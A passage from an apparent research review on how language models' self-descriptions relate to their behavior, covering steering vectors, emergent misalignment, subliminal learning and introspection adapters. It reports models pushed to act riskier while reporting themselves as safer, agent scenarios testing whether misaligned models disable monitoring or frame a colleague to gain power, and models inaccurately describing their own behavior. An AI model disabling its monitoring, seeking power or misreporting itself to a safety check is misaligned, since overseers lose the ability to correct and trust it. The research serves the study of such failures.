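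These subtractions removed less than 1 percent of a vector's length, but even a small overlap can matter. In the test of surface cues, removing 5 percent of an instruction vector's length reduced its effect by 59 percent. The result is therefore more informative than the similar test on risk and code vectors by Bozoukov and colleagues.

To test whether the vectors nevertheless depend on the same later processing, the researchers removed directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, much as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal. The separation was less clean in this test. Removing the own-choice directions left the task instructions with only 29 percent of their effect on self-report.

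That could indicate a shared pathway, but the researchers do not interpret it, and another result gives good reason for caution. Removing the 12 surface directions from the activations eliminated self-report steering, while removing 12 random directions left it intact. Some of the surface directions concern numbers and rating scales, and the model may need them to turn any internal state into a number, such as a rating or a count of cards. The two outputs could then share a process for producing numbers but not an attitude to risk.

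### Making a model contradict itself

Blending two vectors tests the separation in another way. The researchers took a vector B that moves play and a vector S that moves self-report and combined them as

v = (1 − β)B ± βS

The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and each blend was rescaled to the same length. A plus sign pushes play and self-report in the same direction, while a minus sign pushes them in opposite directions.

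Changing the sign from plus to minus raised the share of blends that made the model act riskier but sound safer, or the reverse, from 8.5 to 77.4 percent. If a single direction controlled both outputs, every blend would have moved them the same way. With the minus sign, the share was 89 percent in Qwen, 83 in Llama, 70 in Ministral and 69 in OLMo. The models were about as easy to push into understating their risk-taking as into overstating it, although understating it would be more dangerous in a safety check.

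Contradictions were harder to produce in some of these models than in others, and the pattern suggests a weak link between self-report and card play. Blends with a minus sign were less likely to succeed when B alone also moved self-report slightly in the same direction as play. Each extra unit of this spillover lowered the success rate by about 3.8 percentage points. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the rate of contradictions from 66 to 87 percent but cut the effect on card play from 42.4 to 8.8.

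These rates exclude Qwen and OLMo on DOSPERT, where S did not push questionnaire answers towards risk. With them included, the overall rate is 70.5 percent. The blends also add less evidence than the percentages suggest, since B mainly changes play and S mainly changes self-report, so a mixture of the two should produce roughly the observed results.

### Why one trained vector moved both

In Gemma 3 12B, a vector trained only on choices between risky and safe gambles also changed how the model described itself. But none of the nine vectors reliably changed the model's self-descriptions once the surface cues were removed.

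Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training on risky choices can strengthen a weak link between what a model says about itself and what it does. That could happen when fine-tuning changes many weights, but it doesn't explain the Gemma vector well, because the rest of the network stayed frozen. Training could only find a direction that already affected both. The nine methods may have missed such a direction because none of them searched for a vector that changes the model's decisions.

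The Gemma vector might also contain two separate parts, like the vector v = (3, 4) in the earlier example. Training rewarded only the choice of letter, so the earlier argument against this still applies. Researchers could test the two-part explanation by building self-report vectors in Gemma from descriptions of risk-takers and removing the part of the trained vector that lies along them. If the remaining vector still affected choices but no longer affected self-report, that would strongly support the explanation.

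Differences between the tests may not be a complete answer, but they probably explain much of the conflict.

The Gemma gambles were similar to the questions about its attitude to risk, since in both the model was asked in plain words which of two kinds of option is better. The October study compared the number of cards or pumps a model chose with questionnaires that mostly concern other parts of life. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* also found that narrower questions predicted behavior better than the Big Five did.

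The vectors also came from different data. The Gemma vector had to work on about 230 gambles with varied content, which favors something general such as a taste for risk. Each own-choice vector came from at most 60 situations in one game, and the model's preferences were the same in all of them. Testing the trained Gemma vector on both games and both questionnaires would separate these explanations. If it changed the model's responses on all four, the source of the vector would matter most. If it changed them only on the gambles and the questions that resemble them, the apparent link in Gemma would be due in large part to the similarity of its tests.

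Kocielnik and colleagues studied finished chat models, so it is also unknown how stated and enacted risk became separate in the four models they steered. Pretraining may have left the two on different directions, or chat training may have changed only one of them. Han and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, but only on self-report. Both studies included Qwen2.5 7B, and repeating the steering tests on its base version would show whether the separation existed before chat training. The tests would work on a base model because they need only the probabilities of the possible answers.

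## Training a model's self-description directly

Most of the fine-tunes described so far taught a model to act in a certain way, and researchers then checked whether its self-description changed too. The reverse experiment is to train only what a model says about itself and check whether its behavior changes. It should change if the two share a pathway; otherwise, the model can learn to describe itself differently and go on acting as before.

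### Self-reports from a misaligned model

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a copy of GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned by training it on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They then collected its answers to questions designed to draw out claims about consciousness, and trained the original GPT-4.1 on those answers.

They scored misalignment with four tests. Two covered ordinary answers, measuring errors on TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions) and harmful replies to the eight standard questions. The other two put the model in the role of an agent and tested whether it would disable its monitoring and whether it would frame a colleague to gain more power over company resources.

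The model trained on the reports had a slightly higher average misalignment score than the misaligned model that wrote them. The increase came entirely from the two agent scenarios, and its ordinary answers were less misaligned. Training on self-reports from the unmodified GPT-4.1 had no similar effect, so learning to talk about itself was not enough to cause the change.

This looks like behavior following self-description, but the scenarios gave the model no tools, so even the agentic scores reflect only what it wrote that it would do. The result also comes from one model and one harmful dataset. A larger problem is that the reports may have passed on the misalignment regardless of their meaning. Tagade and colleagues say that the result might be expected from *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires another's traits from text unrelated to those traits. For example, the Qwen model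 came to favor cats after training on number sequences.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's output is w·x, where w is its weights and x represents the text. Harmful training changes the weights of one copy by d. If the original model learns to imitate that copy on a text x, each small training step changes its weights by a positive multiple of (d·x)x. This step's component along d is proportional to (d·x)², which is never negative. Imitation therefore moves the original towards the misaligned copy, or leaves it unchanged if d·x is zero, whatever the text is about.

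For example, suppose d = (3, 4), the first weight controls misconduct, and the reports correspond to x = (1, 2). If the original model starts at (0, 0) and learns to match the reports exactly, it ends at (2.2, 4.4). It gains 2.2 of the 3 units of misconduct, even though the reports need not mention misconduct. Real networks are not linear, but the two copies of GPT-4.1 started from the same weights.

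The comparison with reports from the unmodified GPT-4.1 can't rule this out, because those reports lack both the misaligned claims and the traces of misaligned weights. Researchers could have an unrelated model paraphrase the misaligned reports, which would keep their claims but remove most of the traces. They could also train GPT-4.1 on the misaligned copy's answers about a neutral subject. If the paraphrased reports still caused misalignment and the neutral answers did not, the content of the self-descriptions would be the likelier cause.

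### Learning to recognize its own summaries

Another intervention in the same study trains models to recognize their own writing, a kind of self-report that makes no claims about character. The model reads a news article and two summaries of it, one by the model and one by Claude 2.1, and must pick its own. The researchers chose this task because harmful fine-tuning usually reduced models' accuracy on it to about chance. Harmful fine-tuning also made most models' answers to "Who are you?" inaccurate and inconsistent.

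Training on 2,000 of these comparisons after the harmful training reduced GPT-4.1's average misalignment from 0.49 to nearly its original level of 0.03. But training on correct medical advice, correct financial advice or general knowledge questions worked about as well, and in Qwen2.5 32B it worked better. Training a misaligned Qwen model to count words also helped, but only when the harmful dataset had made it worse at doing so. Tagade and colleagues suggest that repair works by restoring abilities that harmful training had damaged. If so, a model's ability to recognize its own writing may be just one of these.

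Self-recognition training stood out more when it came before the training that causes misalignment. In GPT-4.1, it was the only one of the four kinds of training that reduced later misalignment on all four tests. Training Qwen first on correct financial and medical advice made it more misaligned after later training on risky financial advice, while self-recognition did not substantially worsen misalignment in any model tested. In Seed-OSS 36B, however, correct medical advice protected better than self-recognition against the risky financial data.

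The researchers also trained models on the same comparisons with random labels. In Qwen and Seed, this training increased misalignment whether it came before or after the harmful training. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions. The researchers conclude that harmful fine-tuning destabilizes the model's character more than it installs a coherent bad one. However, random labels might increase misalignment on any task, so supporting this conclusion requires a comparison with random labels on a task unrelated to identity.

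It is also compatible with the coherent personas that Weckauff's team found in Qwen models trained on financial and medical advice. The question "Who are you?" mainly tests whether a model can name itself and its developer. A model could lose that ability and still consistently identify a misaligned system as the one it resembles.

### Claims of consciousness before and after harmful training

Weckauff and colleagues trained models on both self-descriptions and bad advice about finance, sports or medicine, and varied the order. The self-descriptions were 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious and have feelings while still identifying as an AI.

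A model trained to claim consciousness and then trained on bad advice rated itself as more misaligned than a model trained only on the bad advice, but it gave harmful responses about as often. The earlier training therefore increased the shift in the model's self-description but barely changed its conduct, which is hard to explain if one quantity controls both. A ceiling effect may have hidden some of the change in conduct, because the bad advice alone already led these models to give at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to most questions.

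When training on the consciousness claims came second, both self-assessed misalignment and harmful responses fell. This looks more like a shared cause, but the claims themselves were probably not responsible, because training the assistant to *deny* consciousness reduced harmful responses by about as much. Additional training alone does not explain the reduction either, because a third dataset, in which the assistant claims to be self-aware and able to reflect on its behavior, did not reproduce it.

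The researchers suggest that claiming and denying consciousness both strengthen the ordinary Assistant persona, because the model speaks as an AI about its own nature in both cases. That explanation would also have to account for the self-awareness data, which seems to do the same. Each condition used a single random seed, so some of these differences may not be reliable.

The consciousness examples come from *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), by James Chua and colleagues. As Weckauff and colleagues describe it, models trained to claim consciousness also changed their preferences about being monitored, having autonomy and keeping their identity. They disliked changes to their persona more and reported more empathy for people. Training a model to make one claim about itself can evidently change other claims that the training did not include. But in the experiments on bad advice, training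 a model's claims about itself changed its conduct in only one of the two orders.

### Reactions to a late bus

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on indirect self-descriptions and measured the effects on unrelated tasks. They relied on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioral therapy. According to Beck, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they keep trying.

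The researchers wrote reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone who held one of six core beliefs. Three were the beliefs that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the other three were their opposites. For each belief, they trained a separate adapter on about 343 reactions, in ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions.

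They then gave the models a questionnaire in which each of the six possible replies expressed a different belief. Some questions covered things that the training had not, such as general statements about oneself, ways of coping and explanations of events. Before training, the models chose each belief on these questions 16.7 percent of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce this increase.

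For behavior, the researchers compared each negative belief with its opposite in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, trained with different random seeds, and one version each of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. They had predicted which belief should affect which task. Two predictions held in all five sets of models:

| Behavior | Models | Effect of the predicted belief | Effects of the other two beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
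| Answering "I don't know" | Llama and Qwen | +6.8 to +15.8 points (incapable) | At most +3.2 |
| Answering "I don't know" | Gemma | +11.9 (incapable) | +7.4 and +6.2 |
| Stating a need of its own | Llama and Qwen | −12.5 to −15.3 (worthless) | −3.9 to −7.9 |
| Stating a need of its own | Gemma | −6.9 (worthless) | −0.6 and −1.7 |

Without the option to say "I don't know", the "incapable" models answered about as many questions correctly as the "capable" ones, so they had not lost knowledge. On questions that both answered correctly without that option, the "incapable" models were about three to six times as likely to choose it when it was available. They were also more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong.

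These results show that training on what a model says in the first person can change what it does elsewhere. However, the two clearest effects were on saying "I don't know" and stating a need, which are close to self-description because the model is talking about its own knowledge or needs. Stopping after criticism is further from self-description. Of the 17 measures of behavior, several changed no matter which negative belief the model had, and conformity did not change. Models with *positive* beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, which contradicted the theory.

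Wu and colleagues also put the belief in the prompt instead of training it in. This reproduced the behavioral effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions were competence-related tasks in Qwen3 8B, where only fine-tuning worked. Existing models can therefore usually connect a stated belief with the matching behavior, so training may only need to activate a connection they already have.

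The belief extended beyond the model. When the researchers asked the same questions about a person called Jordan, who never appeared in the training data, judgments about Jordan shifted about as much as judgments about the model. This suggests that training changed a general outlook, which then affected the model's self-description along with its other judgments. The same comparison is still missing for the risk vector in Gemma 3.

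Training may have made some replies more likely regardless of the question, which could explain much of the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers subtracted each reply's likelihood after a neutral prompt. The shift then fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favored the trained belief over the others, so most of the change did not depend on the situation in the question.

They also found a direction for each belief, using only questions about immediate reactions. Adding this direction to an untrained model also shifted its answers to the other kinds of question, but by at most 30 to 60 percent as much as training did. This is good evidence that different kinds of self-description share a direction. But they tested the direction only on the questionnaire, not on the behavioral tasks. Adding the "incapable" direction while a model answers factual questions would show whether that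 direction also makes it say "I don't know".

### Training on a record of past behavior

Developers might instead want to train a model to describe itself accurately, but tests by Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have little self-knowledge to build on. When models saw only a description of a situation, the correlation between their predicted and actual behavior was 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, a model's predictions about itself matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 compared with 0.27). Larger models were not detectably better. The one consistent effect of naming the model as the subject was that it reported less harmful behavior than it predicted for AI agents in general.

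The researchers then fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own tendency to agree with statements. They tested the models on 40 categories left out of training, and measured the models' behavior again because the fine-tuning might have changed it.

| Model | Self-prediction before training | After training, compared with new behavior | After training, compared with old behavior | Change in behavior |
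|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The middle three columns of numbers are correlations. Training the models to predict their own behavior also changed that behavior, most of all in Llama. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama now partly describes how it behaved before the training. That description fits Qwen's figures better, because Qwen's predictions match its old behavior more closely than its new behavior. Llama's predictions match its new behavior more closely, even though it was trained to predict its old behavior.

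One possible reason is that Llama's behavior moved towards its predictions, which would be a direct case of behavior following self-description. Ordinary drift from fine-tuning could also have changed Llama's behavior. To test which explanation is right, researchers could train Llama on another model's records, labeled as Llama's own, and check whether it starts to behave like that model.

The improvement was also narrow. Self-reports became more accurate in all four models on a test of discrimination, but they did not improve consistently on other kinds of behavior. In three of the models, part of the gain on the discrimination test came from their behavior becoming more typical of AI models in general.

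Another form of training taught models to predict a property of their response to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation for its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model already represents much of its coming response while it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the report. In their view, no single run represents how often the model misbehaves across many situations, so training can only add that rate as a memorized fact. They did not examine the models' internals to test this. If they are right, a fixed preference should be easier to report than a rate, which might be why some models learned to describe their hidden preferences without any training on reports.

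In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning on a wider range of questions, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. Even strong models fail simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a math problem and predicted that an added misleading statement would not change their answer. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini's in all ten.

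Training improved the average score in three families of open models and often helped, though unevenly, with kinds of questions not included in the training. But a trained Qwen model sometimes predicted Llama's behavior better than a trained Llama model did. In a comparison of Qwen3 8B with GPT-OSS 20B, a model predicted its own behavior better than the other model could, but other comparisons did not consistently show this advantage. Zeng and colleagues therefore do not claim that training gave models special access to their own decisions. Much of the improvement could come from learning how language models in general respond to edits.

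### Reporting what fine-tuning changed

Two methods from 2026 train a model to describe how an earlier fine-tune changed it. Both build on Introspection Adapters, by Keshav Shenoy and colleagues, which trains one LoRA adapter on many models with known, implanted behaviors and then applies it to new models.

Kutsyk and Zieliński call their method SAR. It trains a separate adapter for each model under investigation and needs the data from that model's fine-tuning. First, it computes a behavior direction by subtracting the model's average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on its fine-tuning prompts. It then trains the adapter on 37 general questions, such as whether there is anything unusual about how the model responds. The loss has three parts:

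loss = text loss + alignment loss + 10 × stability loss

The text loss keeps the answers fluent. The alignment loss pushes the activations towards the behavior direction while the model answers, until the cosine similarity between the activations and that direction reaches 0.2. The stability loss discourages the model from performing the behavior instead of describing it, for example by replying in French when it should say that it sometimes switches to French.

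The researchers tested SAR on seven implanted behaviors in Qwen3 14B and on a control with no implanted behavior. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right behavior. SAR's hit rate averaged 66 percent, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Introspection Adapter. The adapter scored 100 percent on a model that inserted French phrases and zero on one that switched to French entirely. SAR also worked on four behaviors in a Gemma model, averaging 62 percent.

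This measure is lenient, since a one-in-five chance of being right on each answer would give a hit rate of 67 percent. About 29 percent of SAR's answers described a distinctive behavior that the model did not have, compared with 59 percent for the earlier method. SAR's reports also identify only the behavior, and the trigger they give for it is often made up.

The reports seem to depend on what the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied SAR to five checkpoints of the model that learned to switch to French. The hit rate was at most 8 percent while the model had barely learned the behavior and rose above 50 percent once the model had learned it, although the training data stayed the same. Replacing the behavior direction with a random one produced no correct reports.

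Without SAR, most of these models rarely or never reported their hidden behavior, so the adapter has to make the behavior direction active during self-report. But the adapter's training questions never mention the behavior, so the model's ability to put an active direction into words must largely have existed before the adapter was trained. The risk vector in Gemma 3 didn't require an adapter for self-report, probably because it was already active on every prompt.

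Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied unintended side effects of fine-tuning. They collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face and measured how each version's responses to harmful requests differed from the original model's in 13 categories. They then trained an adapter, DAIA, to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. The table compares DAIA's accuracy on models or categories left out of the training with that of two simpler methods: always giving the most common answer and using a probe.

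| Test | Model | Most common answer | Probe | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen | 64.6% | 66.4% | 72.6% |
| New models, familiar categories | Gemma | 53.7% | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 43.7% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Gemma | 45.0% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 48.4% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
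| New models, new categories | Gemma | 51.0% | 47.1% | 51.9% |

DAIA generalizes to some extent, but when both the model and the category are new, it does better than always guessing the most common answer by 8 points in Qwen and by less than 1 in Gemma. The probe often does nearly as well as DAIA, so a simple classifier can recover much of the information. DAIA can also write a description of the change, and it did this better than the untrained models and a standard adapter in every test.

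DAIA builds more of the link than SAR does. It passes the outputs of the fine-tuning adapter and the original weights separately through newly trained matrices, then adds the result to the original output, whereas the adapter's output would normally be added directly. The fine-tuning therefore affects the model only through the new matrices while it writes its report, and the model runs differently than when it answers a harmful request. Adding the fine-tuning output back in the normal way made the reports less accurate on average in the hardest Qwen test, although the results varied widely between runs. When Yoshida and colleagues swapped this output between a safer and a riskier model, the report shifted towards the other model's more strongly with DAIA than with a standard adapter. The report thus depends causally on the change that fine-tuning made, but largely through a pathway that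 DAIA added.
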